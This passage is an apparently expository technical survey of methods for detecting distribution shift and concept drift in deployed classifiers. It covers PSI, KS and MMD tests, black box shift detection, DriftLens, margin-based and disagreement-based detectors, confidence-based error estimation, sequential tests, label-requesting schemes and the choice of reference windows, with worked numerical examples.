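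Banks and other lenders often use a measure of size instead of a p-value. The *population stability index* (PSI) sorts the reference data into bins, typically ten with equal numbers of cases, and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = sum over bins of (c − r) × ln(c/r)

Here r is a bin's share of the reference window and c is its share of the current one. The measure also works for categories. If wallet payments grow from 5% of transactions to 10%, and all other transactions form a second bin, the PSI is 0.05 × ln(2) + (−0.05) × ln(0.90/0.95), or about 0.04. If wallet payments grow to 40%, the PSI is 0.89. A common alarm threshold is 0.2, which the PSI would reach if wallet payments grew to about 19% of transactions.

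More data does not make the PSI more sensitive to trivial changes, because the threshold is fixed. In small samples, however, random variation can raise the PSI substantially. With ten bins, a large reference window and n current cases, this variation alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9/n. For 50 cases that is 0.18, almost at the alarm threshold, and for 1,000 it is 0.009.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how batch size affects false alarms, using census data with 14 features. In each of five runs, the detectors compared 30 daily batches with the reference data they were drawn from, so every alarm was false. The PSI gave an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 with batches of 100, on about 12 with batches of 150, on fewer than two with batches of 200, and on none with batches of 300 or more.

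Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed figures don't support this. The KS test gave a false alarm on 0.2 to 0.4 days in 30 at most batch sizes, with or without the correction. Fourteen uncorrected tests at the 5% level should give false alarms on about 15 days in 30 if the features are independent, so the software probably applied a correction both times.

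A sensible monitor uses both a p-value, to avoid reacting to noise, and a minimum size, such as a PSI of 0.2 or a D of 0.05, to avoid reacting to trivial changes. The right minimum depends on how much harm a change of that size does, which neither test measures.

### Testing all features together

Testing features separately misses changes in the relationship between them. For example, large purchases might happen mostly by day and small ones mostly at night, and then the pattern might reverse. If the distribution of amounts and the distribution of hours each stay the same, a KS test on either feature will not detect the change.

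*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole cases. It uses a *kernel*, a formula that scores the similarity of two cases from 1 if they are identical down to nearly 0 if they are far apart. The usual choice is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two cases and σ is often the median distance in the data. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity across the two

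If both windows come from the same distribution, cases are as similar across windows as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. A *permutation test* turns MMD² into a p-value. It pools all the cases, divides them at random into two new groups, recomputes MMD², and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give an MMD² at least as large as that of the original windows.

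For example, suppose the reference window contains 0 and 1, the current window contains 2 and 3, and σ = 1. The similarity within each window is 0.61 and the average similarity between the windows is 0.22, so MMD² = 0.61 + 0.61 − 0.44, or about 0.77. There are only three ways to split the four numbers into two pairs, and the other two give MMD² values of −0.12 and −0.64. The real split has the highest value of the three, but that gives a p-value of one in three, or 33%, so four cases are too few to establish a difference between the windows.

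MMD compares every case with every other, so ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as much work. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* tried an approximation that takes less work. On synthetic vectors of 768 numbers, it led to the same decisions as the exact version. MMD can also miss a change in one feature, because the unchanged features dilute it. When Singh gradually shifted only the age column, by up to 20 years, MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing, while the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. A feature with large numerical values can dominate the distances, so it helps to rescale features first.

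The *classifier two-sample test* trains a model to tell old cases from new ones. Rabanser and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Label the reference cases 0 and the current cases 1, whatever their true labels.
2. Train a classifier on half of each group.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is higher than guessing would plausibly give.

If the windows are equally large and have the same distribution, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%. With 1,000 held-out cases, an accuracy of about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000, 50.3% is enough, so very small differences become significant in large samples, as they do in the KS test. The classifier can learn which combination of features has changed, and can then list the cases that look most unlike the old data. This is how Rabanser and colleagues noticed the sixes in MNIST. However,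 every comparison requires a new classifier, and training it uses half the data.

### What to compare

Each of these tests can run on the raw inputs or on something computed from them. Raw features suit a table of transactions, where each column has a meaning, but they are a poor choice for images and text, which contain thousands of pixels or words that each carry little information.

One remedy is to reduce the data to fewer numbers before testing. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only those. A random projection keeps random mixtures of features, which takes less computation. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a short vector from which it can rebuild the original, and the tests can use that vector.

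The monitored model already reduces its inputs in a similar way. Its outputs summarize an input in terms of the task, and its *embeddings*, the vectors of activations from a late layer, hold more detail than its outputs. Testing the outputs ignores changes that don't affect the model's predictions, which reduces irrelevant alarms. But any reduction maps many different inputs to the same numbers, so the test will miss some shifts. Rabanser and colleagues accept this risk because they expect such shifts to be rare unless someone engineers them, as a fraudster does by disguising purchases as ordinary ones.

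### Black box shift detection

One argument for testing a model's outputs is a proof by Lipton and colleagues that, under label shift, comparing predictions is enough to tell whether the true labels have changed in frequency. They call the method *black box shift detection* because it uses only the model's predictions, not its internals.

Write p for the reference distribution, q for the current one and ŷ for the model's prediction. The argument has four steps:

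1. Under label shift, the inputs that go with each label stay the same, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). Since the model computes ŷ from x alone, q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). In the fraud example, the true-positive and false-positive rates carry over to the new data.
2. The overall frequency of each prediction is therefore q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) × q(y), summed over the true labels y.
3. Collect the values p(ŷ|y) in a *confusion matrix* C, with a row for each prediction and a column for each true label. In matrix form, q_ŷ = C q_y for the current data and p_ŷ = C p_y for the reference data. Subtracting gives q_ŷ − p_ŷ = C (q_y − p_y).
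4. If C is *invertible*, meaning that one can recover the label frequencies from the prediction frequencies, the left side is zero only when q_y = p_y. The predictions change in frequency exactly when the labels do.

Every label in the new data must also occur in the training data, since otherwise C has no column for it.

With two labels, the same equation gives an estimate of the current fraud rate:

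fraud rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The fraud classifier from the earlier sections catches 75% of frauds and flags 0.852% of honest transactions. If its flags rise from 1,000 to 2,335 in 100,000 transactions, the estimated fraud rate is (2.335 − 0.852)/(75 − 0.852), or 2.0%. The method correctly estimates a tenfold rise in fraud without new labels, even though the classifier misses a quarter of frauds and more than a third of its flags are wrong.

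In the formula, invertibility means that the model flags fraudulent and honest transactions at different rates. If the rates are equal, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information about fraud. If they are close, the estimate exists, but small random changes in the flag rate change it a lot. In Lipton and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the test detected label shift more reliably when the classifier was better. It beat kernel tests on the images themselves and came close to a test that used the true labels.

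The label-shift assumption is harder to check. In the disguised-fraud example, 200 frauds still occur each day, but the classifier catches only 60, and its flags fall from 1,000 to 910. The formula gives a fraud rate of 0.08%, or about 80 frauds a day, so a manager might conclude that fraud had fallen by more than half. The estimate is wrong because the disguise changed p(x|y), and that change can't be detected from the unlabelled flags.

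### Which combination detects most

*Failing Loudly* set the early benchmark for these choices. Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is a set of small color photographs. Both datasets have ten classes. They altered the test sets by adding noise to the images, rotating, shifting and zooming them, making small changes designed to fool a classifier, and removing images of one class. They varied the strength of the changes and applied many of them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Each detector received between 10 and 10,000 images from an altered test set, and they repeated everything on five random splits. The table shows the share of shifts that each of several combinations detected.

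| Data compared | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities | KS with Bonferroni | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS with Bonferroni | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Raw pixels | Classifier test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The KS test on the model's class probabilities detected the most shifts overall, which surprised the researchers because most of the shifts violated the test's label-shift assumption. The test is practical because the owner of a classifier already has its outputs. With 1,000 images, it still missed three shifts in ten, detecting 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones. When only 10% of the images had changed, it needed 10,000 images to detect 66% of shifts. Removing one class, the only pure label shift in the set, was among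 the hardest changes to detect.

Later work found that the best choice depends on the data. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) repeated the comparison on 21 tables of real data, with a random forest as the monitored model. With 1,000 cases, KS tests on the raw features were right 69% of the time, the classifier test 66%, and KS tests on the model's outputs 54%. Tests on the outputs did better only under label shift. Tests on the features always detected biased undersampling of the data, while tests on the outputs detected it 44% of the time. Randomizing some of the random forest's predictions weakened the tests on the outputs further.

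Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also found the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. A two-class model's probabilities add up to 1, so KS tests on the two probabilities give the same result, yet the correction halves the significance level. Instead, they compared random splits of the reference data 100 times and chose the level at which only 5% of those comparisons signalled a difference. With this adjustment, a combination of tests on features and outputs was right 75% of the time with 1,000 cases and 83% with 2,000, the best results in the study.

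For large images, tests on a network's outputs worked well when given enough images. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) compared detectors on three networks using ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes. It measured how well each detector's score separated shifted windows from normal ones. With ResNet50, one of the networks, KS tests on the class probabilities had an AUROC of 0.61 for windows of 10 images, 0.89 for 100 and 1.00 for 1,000. KS tests on the embeddings started higher, at 0.72, but reached only 0.86. MMD on the embeddings did better than either with 10 images and then leveled off at about 0.83, though the researchers limited its reference sample to 1,000 images to save time.

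Their own method did better overall, with KS tests on class probabilities second. Their method picks ten confidence thresholds and records what share of normal images exceeds each. It raises an alarm if too few new images do. It stores only ten pairs of numbers instead of the whole reference set. With a simulated reference set of a million images, a check took less than a thousandth of a second, against 95 seconds for the KS tests. Much of that gap is avoidable, since a program can sort the reference data once and reuse the result.

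There is less evidence on text. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran KS tests on the scores of four models that rate prompts as safe or harmful. The monitor used sliding windows of 100 or 200 prompts. In 87% of streams, it detected the shift and raised no false alarm on a matching stream without one. This was a fairly easy task, because the reference prompts were benign and the shifted ones mostly harmful. Leong points out that a change in scores does not show that the models became less accurate. The false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on mixed traffic like that of a real service, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on such traffic.

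### DriftLens and the distance between embeddings

DriftLens is the classical method closest to monitoring a model's internals, because it works on embeddings and needs no labels. Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* as a detector for classifiers of text, images and sound. DriftLens summarizes each set of embeddings as a *multivariate Gaussian*, a bell curve in many dimensions defined by a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

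The setup takes place once, before deployment:

1. Run the training data through the model, collect the embeddings and reduce them with PCA, to 150 numbers each in most of the experiments.
2. Compute the mean μ_b and covariance Σ_b of the reduced embeddings. Do the same separately for each label the model predicts.
3. Draw 10,000 random windows from held-out data without drift, and compute each window's distance from the training data.
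4. Discard the largest 1% of these distances and use the largest remaining one as the alarm threshold.

In operation, DriftLens computes the mean μ_w and covariance Σ_w of each new window and measures the *Fréchet distance*:

distance = ‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2√(Σ_b Σ_w))

The first term is the squared distance between the means, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, the distance is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. The distances computed separately for each predicted label suggest which predictions the drift affects most.

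Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens in 17 cases with six types of network. In most cases, the drift was a class the network had never seen, such as science and technology stories sent to a classifier trained on world, business and sports news. In others, the drift was image blur or people unlike those in the training data. The preprint of the same title, by Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), gives alarm rates for windows with different shares of drifted inputs. The table shows two of the experiments, both with windows of 500 inputs.

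| Data and detector | No drift (false alarms) | 5% drifted | 10% drifted | 20% drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, KS | 0% | 1% | 21% | 100% |
| News, MMD | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| News, DriftLens | 1% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Voices, KS | 90% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Voices, MMD | 86% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Voices, DriftLens | 3% | 7% | 17% | 42% |

On the news stories, DriftLens detected drift when only 25 of the 500 stories were of a new kind. On the voice recordings, where the drift consisted of unfamiliar English accents, the other two detectors were useless because they raised an alarm on almost every window. DriftLens raised few false alarms there but missed most of the drift. Across all the experiments, it scored higher than four other detectors in 15 of the 17 cases, on a measure that combines detection rate and false alarms.

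Some of that lead may come from how the researchers set the thresholds. The other detectors used a standard 5% level and compared new data with the training data. A network often produces slightly different embeddings for examples it trained on than for new ones of the same kind, and a sensitive test will detect that difference. DriftLens accounts for the difference by setting its threshold on held-out data, and KS or MMD might do much better with thresholds set the same way. DriftLens still gives more false alarms than it should. Discarding 1% of the distances should give a false alarm rate of about 1%, but on one set of newsgroup posts the rate was 8% with windows of 250 and 16% with windows of 1,000.

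DriftLens is fast because it keeps only the means and covariances of the reference data. Greco and colleagues found that it took at most 0.2 seconds per window on a laptop, with up to 500,000 reference examples and 10,000 new ones, not counting the time to compute the embeddings. It was at least five times as fast as the other detectors. When the researchers increased the share of drifted cases, the rank correlation between that share and the distance was 0.99, so an owner can follow changes in the amount of drift as well as wait for an alarm.

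The main limitation is that two different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. For example, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has the same mean and variance as a distribution in which half the values are −1 and half are +1. The Fréchet distance between them is zero, whereas the KS statistic is 0.34. The experiments also used windows with roughly equal numbers of each label, so they show little about how DriftLens behaves under label shift. The owner has to recompute the reference values and thresholds after retraining the model.

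DriftLens's PCA step keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, but a linear probe uses a single direction w, along which they may vary little compared with their variation due to topic, language or length. DriftLens could then miss a change that moves every probe score, or raise alarms over changes in topic that don't affect the probe. An owner who uses DriftLens on a probe's activations should also monitor the probe's score.

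## Telling harmful change from harmless change without labels

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 1 for inputs above 0.5 and 0 for the rest. A classifier learns this rule perfectly, and its confidence is highest for inputs far from 0.5. Then the rule reverses, so the right answer is 0 for inputs above 0.5 and 1 for the rest. The classifier's error rate goes from 0 to 100%, but the distributions of its inputs, predictions and confidence scores stay the same.

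No method can detect this change without labels. Without them, a detector's alarms depend only on the inputs and on values computed from them, such as predictions, confidence and embeddings. These have the same distribution before and after the reversal, so the chance of an alarm stays the same. A detector that raised a false alarm in 5% of windows before the reversal will raise an alarm in 5% of windows after it, and more data won't help. The probe for factual statements whose scores swap during a conversation has the same problem.

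Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018), in *Request-and-Reverify*, tested drift detectors on a synthetic stream in which the right answers change but the distribution of inputs does not. Three detectors that begin with unlabelled data, including KS tests on each feature, detected none of the changes. DDM, which had every label, scored 0.94 for both precision and recall. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) accept the same limit in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a paper from American Express. They write that without labels they can detect virtual drift, or virtual and real drift together, but not real drift alone.

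The survey by Hinder and colleagues defines drift as dependence on time, which gives the argument a general form. Drift is virtual if the input X depends on the time T, and real if the label Y depends on T once X is known. (The survey prints "independence" in the sentence on real drift, but the definition requires dependence.) In the example, suppose half the data come from before the reversal. An input of 0.7 is equally likely to come from either period, so X carries no information about T. But an input of 0.7 with the label 0 must come from after the reversal. Detecting this drift therefore requires both X and Y, and a detector without labels has only X.

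### When the data, the best rule and the error rate change separately

A detector can also fail by raising an alarm over a large but harmless change. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) swapped values among the least informative quarter of the features in six data sets, starting at the midpoint of each. The classifier's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on every data set, but a detector that compared the distributions of the features raised at least one alarm on each, and 12 in total. When they instead swapped values among the most informative quarter, accuracy fell by 9 to 40 points.

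Defining harmful change as real drift doesn't work either. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows that the data, the best available rule and the error rate of a fixed model can each change without the others.

In one of their examples, each input is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, and the answer is positive if both have the same sign. At first, the first number is always negative. A linear classifier learns to answer "positive" when the second number is negative, and is always right. Later, the first number is always positive, and the same classifier is always wrong. The rule linking inputs to answers never changed, so this is purely virtual drift. A decision tree could represent the whole rule and work in both periods, provided its training data covered both. No linear classifier can represent the whole rule, and linear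 probes have the same limitation.

The error rate can also rise when the best rule stays the same. If the share of labels that are wrong at random grows from 5% to 15%, a perfect classifier's measured error rate rises from 5% to 15% too, and retraining won't bring it down. It is harder to notice when the best rule changes but the error rate doesn't. Suppose a classifier uses the right cutoff, 0.5, and 10% of labels are random errors, so its error rate is 10%. Then the right cutoff moves to 0.6 and the random errors stop. The old classifier is now wrong on every input between 0.5 and 0.6, which is 10% of them, so its error rate is still 10%. A retrained classifier would make no errors.

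Hinder and colleagues proved that a rise in the error rate is a reliable signal to retrain if the lowest achievable error rate stays constant. Otherwise, the error rate can rise when retraining wouldn't help, or fail to rise when it would. They tested eight types of model on eleven data sets, adding real and virtual drift separately. Virtual drift alone significantly reduced accuracy in all but two combinations of model and data set, and the results for those two were inconclusive.

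In the rest of this section, a change is harmful if it raises the deployed model's error rate. An owner most needs to know whether a change has done this, though the answer doesn't settle whether retraining would help.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an owner who knows the old joint distribution P(X, Y) and the new distribution of inputs exactly still cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data, unless some assumption about the shift determines the new P(Y|X). So no single method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift.

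The pneumonia example shows how much the estimated error rate depends on the type of shift assumed. Suppose a clinic classifies everyone who coughs as having pneumonia. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and 10.1% cough, the clinic is wrong about 10.0% of patients. Then the share who cough rises to 14%. Under label shift, pneumonia has spread to 5% of patients, and the clinic is still wrong about 10.0% of them. Under covariate shift, a coughing patient is as likely to have pneumonia as before, perhaps because a cold is going around, and the clinic is now wrong about 13.9% of patients. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so the clinic can't use them to work out which figure is right.

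Black box shift detection deals with this by assuming label shift. The methods below make other assumptions, and all of them fail on the reversed rule described at the start of this section.

### Counting the cases near the boundary

Sethi and Kantardzic assume that harmful changes alter the number of cases the classifier is unsure about. Their method, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), tracks the share of inputs that fall in the classifier's *margin*, the region close to its decision boundary. For a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest gap, an input x is in the margin if w·x + b lies between −1 and 1. For models without a natural margin, MD3 uses 20 decision trees, each trained on a random half of the features, and counts the inputs on which the trees' votes are closely split.

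MD3 works as follows:

1. Use the training data to measure the normal margin density and its standard deviation.
2. Keep a moving average of the margin density in new data.
3. If it moves more than two standard deviations from normal, up or down, request labels for the next batch of cases.
4. If accuracy on that batch is more than two standard deviations below normal, retrain the model on it. Otherwise, discard the labels.

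The table shows how four artificial shifts affected a support vector machine with two input features. The distance column gives the Hellinger distance between the old and new inputs, scaled so that 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

| Shift | Distance between inputs | Rise in error rate | Change in margin density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the boundary | 0.58 | 0 points | −4 points |
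| Toward the boundary | 0.58 | 5 points | +42 points |
| One feature changes | 0.33 | 19 points | +43 points |
| Both features change together | 0.69 | 50 points | −5 points |

The method is attractive because margin density can distinguish harmful from harmless shifts of the same size, as the first two rows show. It fails in the last row, where the inputs jumped across the boundary into regions where the classifier was confident but wrong, and the margin density barely changed. Sethi and Kantardzic consider this kind of change rare, because it must affect every important feature at once.

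On four data sets of spam, phishing pages and network attacks, the support vector machine version of MD3 used between 5% and 19% of the labels, and its accuracy was on average within 1.3 points of that of a detector with every label. But when Yu and colleagues ran MD3 on four synthetic streams with the recommended settings, its precision was at most 0.05 and its recall at most 0.16, compared with at least 0.37 and 0.60 for DDM.

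The assumption is particularly doubtful when someone is trying to fool the classifier. A fraudster who makes purchases look ordinary is trying to get them into the region where the classifier is confident they are honest, not into the margin. The rarity of fraud also makes the change hard to detect. In the running example, the classifier misses 90 more frauds a day out of 100,000 transactions. Even if all 90 landed in the margin, its density would rise by only 0.09 percentage points.

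### Comparing the model with other models

Another approach, *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021), trains a "student" model to predict the answers of the deployed model, the "teacher", from the same inputs. After deployment, it records each disagreement between the two as a 1 and each agreement as a 0, and runs a Page-Hinkley test on the results. This needs no labels because the student's target is the teacher's answer rather than the true label.

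This method assumes that a harmful change will also make the student worse at copying the teacher. This is plausible when inputs move to a region the training data didn't cover, since two models that agree on familiar inputs may extrapolate differently. It is less plausible when both models have learned the same outdated rule.

Cerqueira and colleagues compared ten approaches on 19 data streams, retraining the model after each alarm. STUDD's average rank for accuracy was 6.97, where 1 is best, compared with 7.82 for never updating the model and 4.16 for retraining it at regular intervals. In their table of results, STUDD was better than the never-updated model on eight streams, equal on nine and worse on two, although they write that it was better on most.

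STUDD's advantage is that it needs few labels. On a stream of sensor readings from people in different postures, it used 4% of the labels and scored 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of accuracy that corrects for lucky guesses. Regular retraining used 99% of the labels and scored 0.48, and a model that was never updated scored 0.33. On a stream of bicycle rental data, STUDD missed the drift and scored 0.02, while regular retraining scored 0.33. An alarm from STUDD is worth investigating, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works.

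*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduced Detectron, which uses disagreement more aggressively. It trains new classifiers of the same type as the deployed one to agree with it on the original data and disagree with it on the new data. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, these goals conflict, and training will produce little disagreement. If training easily produces disagreement, the original data did little to determine the right answers for the new inputs, and the deployed model's answers there are close to guesses.

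The rate of disagreement needs a benchmark, since a flexible model can always disagree on a few cases. Suppose the new classifiers disagree with the deployed model on 30 of 50 new cases but only 10 of 50 held-out cases from the original data. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. If they instead disagreed on only 12 of the new cases, there would be no reason for concern.

Detectron assumes covariate shift, so P(Y|X) must stay the same. It works with little data. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) adopted it because it needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 samples. But the model's owner must train new classifiers for each check, so Detectron suits a hospital deciding whether to use a model on its own patients better than a payments company checking traffic every hour.

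### Estimating the error rate from confidence

The methods so far raise an alarm without saying how bad the damage is. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), the method proposed by Garg and colleagues, gives an estimate of the new error rate:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled held-out data from the reference period.
2. Find the confidence threshold that puts the same share of those cases below it.
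3. In new data, report the share of cases below this threshold as the estimated error rate.

Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong, and 100 of its predictions on those cases have confidence below 62%. If 180 of the next 1,000 predictions are below 62%, the method estimates an error rate of 18%. It assumes only that the number of predictions below 62% will still equal the number of errors as the data change, even if the low-confidence predictions aren't the wrong ones.

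Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text. Their preferred version misestimated accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new photographs that other researchers had collected for the ImageNet classes. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 6.0 points. A third method, which trains two models on the same data and uses how often they disagree as the estimated error rate, was off by 6.2 points. On Amazon reviews, ATC was off by 1.6 points and the disagreement method by 17.9.

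ATC did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar kinds of object, for example when a classifier trained on some types of vehicle had to recognize others. On four such benchmarks, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.6 to 18.3 points. It still beat the alternatives, but an estimate that may be 18 points off is of little use for detecting a five-point drop in accuracy.

ATC has the same weakness as DDM. It estimates the overall error rate, and missed frauds are too few to affect that rate much. The classifier is also confident about disguised frauds, so the estimated error rate could fall as the true one rises.

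### Testing for harm after every case

An owner who checks an estimated error rate every hour will eventually get a false alarm by chance. A sequential test for harmful shift limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the owner checks. It also starts from a definition of harm. For example, the owner of a classifier with a 10% error rate might tolerate a rate of up to 12% and want to know quickly if the rate reaches 20%.

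With labels, the test can keep a running score that starts at 1. Each error multiplies the score by 0.20/0.12, or 1.67, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.80/0.88, or 0.91. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20. If errors are independent and their true rate is 12% or less, the score stays the same or falls on average with each case. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits the chance of the score ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the alarm takes about 116 cases.

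Small changes within the tolerance don't set off this test, unlike a two-sample test with a lot of data. But it responds slowly after a long stable period. After 1,000 cases at an error rate of 10%, the total is so small that the test needs about 1,450 cases at the new rate of 20% to raise an alarm. Restarting the test regularly shortens the delay, but each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. CUSUM responds faster because its total can't fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

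When new cases have no labels, the owner can train a second model on old labelled cases to estimate how likely the first model is to be wrong. The test then uses these estimates in place of the ones and zeros. A case with a 30% estimated chance of error multiplies the total by about 1.14. The guarantee applies to the estimated error rate, and it covers the true rate only if the second model does not overestimate the errors. If the second model underestimates them, the test will miss harmful changes. In the example of the reversed rule, the second model would estimate that the classifier is never wrong, and the total would shrink with every case.

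### Requesting a few labels

A few labels can replace some of these assumptions. MD3 uses labels to check its alarms, and Yu and colleagues developed this idea into a two-stage test.

The first stage of their better-performing version tracks the model's uncertainty, measured as the distance between its predicted probabilities and a definite answer. A prediction of 70% for one class and 30% for the other is 0.42 away from (1, 0), while one of 99% and 1% is only 0.014 away. When average uncertainty rises significantly, the second stage obtains labels for cases on both sides of the suspected change. It trains a classifier on the older cases and tests it on the newer ones, then does the reverse. It then repeats both tests with the cases shuffled. If the classifiers make many more errors when the cases are split by time than when they are shuffled, the relation between inputs and answers has probably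 changed.

On seven of the eight synthetic streams, this method requested 13% to 35% of the labels and had higher precision than DDM, which used all of them. Its recall was higher than DDM's on three of the seven, equal on one and lower on three. On a real stream of newsgroup messages, it found every change using 31% of the labels, and the regularly updated classifier reached 85% accuracy. Accuracy was 83% with DDM and every label, and 57% with no updates.

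The number of labels saved depends on the first stage, because every false alarm uses up labels. Yu and colleagues' other version begins with KS tests on each feature, and it requested 97% and 98% of the labels on two of the synthetic streams. The second stage can reject false alarms but can't detect a change that the first stage missed. On the eighth stream, where the input distribution stayed the same, neither version requested any labels. An owner who labels cases only after an alarm will therefore miss real drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

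CDSeer avoids this gap by requesting a few labels all the time. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, developed it with the telecoms company Ericsson. It works in four steps:

1. Sort the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar inputs, and ask an expert to label one case from each cluster. This takes ten labels at most.
2. Spread the 15 most recent expert labels to the unlabelled cases, on the assumption that similar inputs have the same answer.
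3. Train an "inspector" model on the result.
4. Run a Page-Hinkley test on the disagreements between the inspector and the deployed model.

This resembles STUDD, except that the inspector learns from new labels, while STUDD's student learns from the deployed model's answers and so copies its outdated rule. The inspector can learn the new rule, and its predictions can then start to differ from the deployed model's.

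One of Pham and colleagues' synthetic streams includes a reversal like the one at the start of this section, with no change in the inputs. CDSeer found 80% of the changes in that stream using 0.6% of the labels, though about half of its alarms were false. In a month of Ericsson's network data, where equipment upgrades had altered the warning signs of congestion, CDSeer found both changes, and 71% of its alarms were correct. ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels when its confidence is low, also found both, but only 14% of its alarms were correct and it used 48% of the labels. It sent the experts 22,459 separate requests, compared with 80 from CDSeer.

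Sethi and Kantardzic calculated that labelling even 0.5% of all tweets would cost $50,000 a day. For the fraud classifier, 0.6% of the traffic is 600 transactions a day. Labelling that many is affordable, but only one or two of them would be fraudulent unless the clustering happened to isolate the frauds. At that rate, it would take about three weeks to collect the 25 frauds needed to detect a fall in recall from 90% to 70%. In the meantime, the inspector would learn mostly from honest transactions and could easily miss the new kind of fraud too.

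## Setting comparison windows and alarm thresholds

With any detector, the owner must choose which older data to compare new data with and how large a difference should raise an alarm. If the older data are badly chosen, the detector can miss a change that continues for a year. Singh warns that a badly chosen threshold can produce so many false alarms that engineers ignore the monitor or switch it off.

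### Fixed, sliding and growing references

The survey by Hinder and colleagues lists the main kinds of reference window. A *fixed* reference, such as the month before deployment, stays the same until the owner resets it. A *sliding* reference moves forward with the data, so the detector might always compare this week with last week. A *growing* reference keeps its starting point and takes in everything that arrives afterwards. (ADWIN's window also grows, but it drops the older part after a change.)

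A sliding reference moves along with slow change, so the detector can miss it. Suppose a feature has a normal distribution, its mean rises by 0.05 standard deviations a week, and the owner uses a KS test to compare 200 cases from each week with 200 from the week before. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, D, is about 0.02, far below the threshold of 0.136. In a year the mean moves 2.6 standard deviations, yet the detector is no more likely to raise an alarm in week 52 than in week 2. With the first week as a fixed reference, D would pass the threshold after about seven weeks and reach 0.81 by the end of the year.

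Collecting more data only partly solves this. With 100,000 cases a week, the threshold falls to 0.006, so even adjacent weeks differ significantly. But an owner who also requires a D of at least 0.05, to avoid reacting to trivial changes, would dismiss all of those alarms. Comparing each week with one further back works better. With a gap of 13 weeks, the shift would be 0.65 standard deviations and D would be 0.25.

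A growing reference shows about half of a steady change. After a year, its average trails the current week by 1.3 standard deviations. The reference does worse after an abrupt change because it takes in the new data, which then start to look normal. *Predictive rank* methods, which learn what to expect partly from the new cases, have a similar weakness. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) shows that the average evidence from each new case shrinks to about (n + 1)/(n + t) of its initial value, where n is the number of reference cases and t the number of new ones. With 1,000 reference cases, it has about halved by the thousandth new case.

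A detector with a fixed reference keeps raising alarms about a change the owner has already accepted, so the owner must replace the reference after retraining the model. With a sliding reference, the alarms stop once the change is over, which makes it easier to tell when the change happened. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in online retail, used a sliding reference on one data set and a fixed one on another. With the fixed reference, any change in the results came from the current data alone, and the method needed much less computation. Running both is sensible where the budget allows.

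### Streams that escape a pair of windows

A two-window test compares the average distribution over one window with the average over the other. If those averages match for every pair of windows the detector compares, it cannot detect the change, whatever test statistic it uses and however much data the windows hold. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) identifies which changes go undetected in this way.

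Suppose a stream delivers 50 cases from one distribution, then 50 from another, and keeps alternating. Any 100 consecutive cases contain 50 from each. A detector that compares each 100 cases with the previous 100 will find no difference, although the distribution changes every 50 cases.

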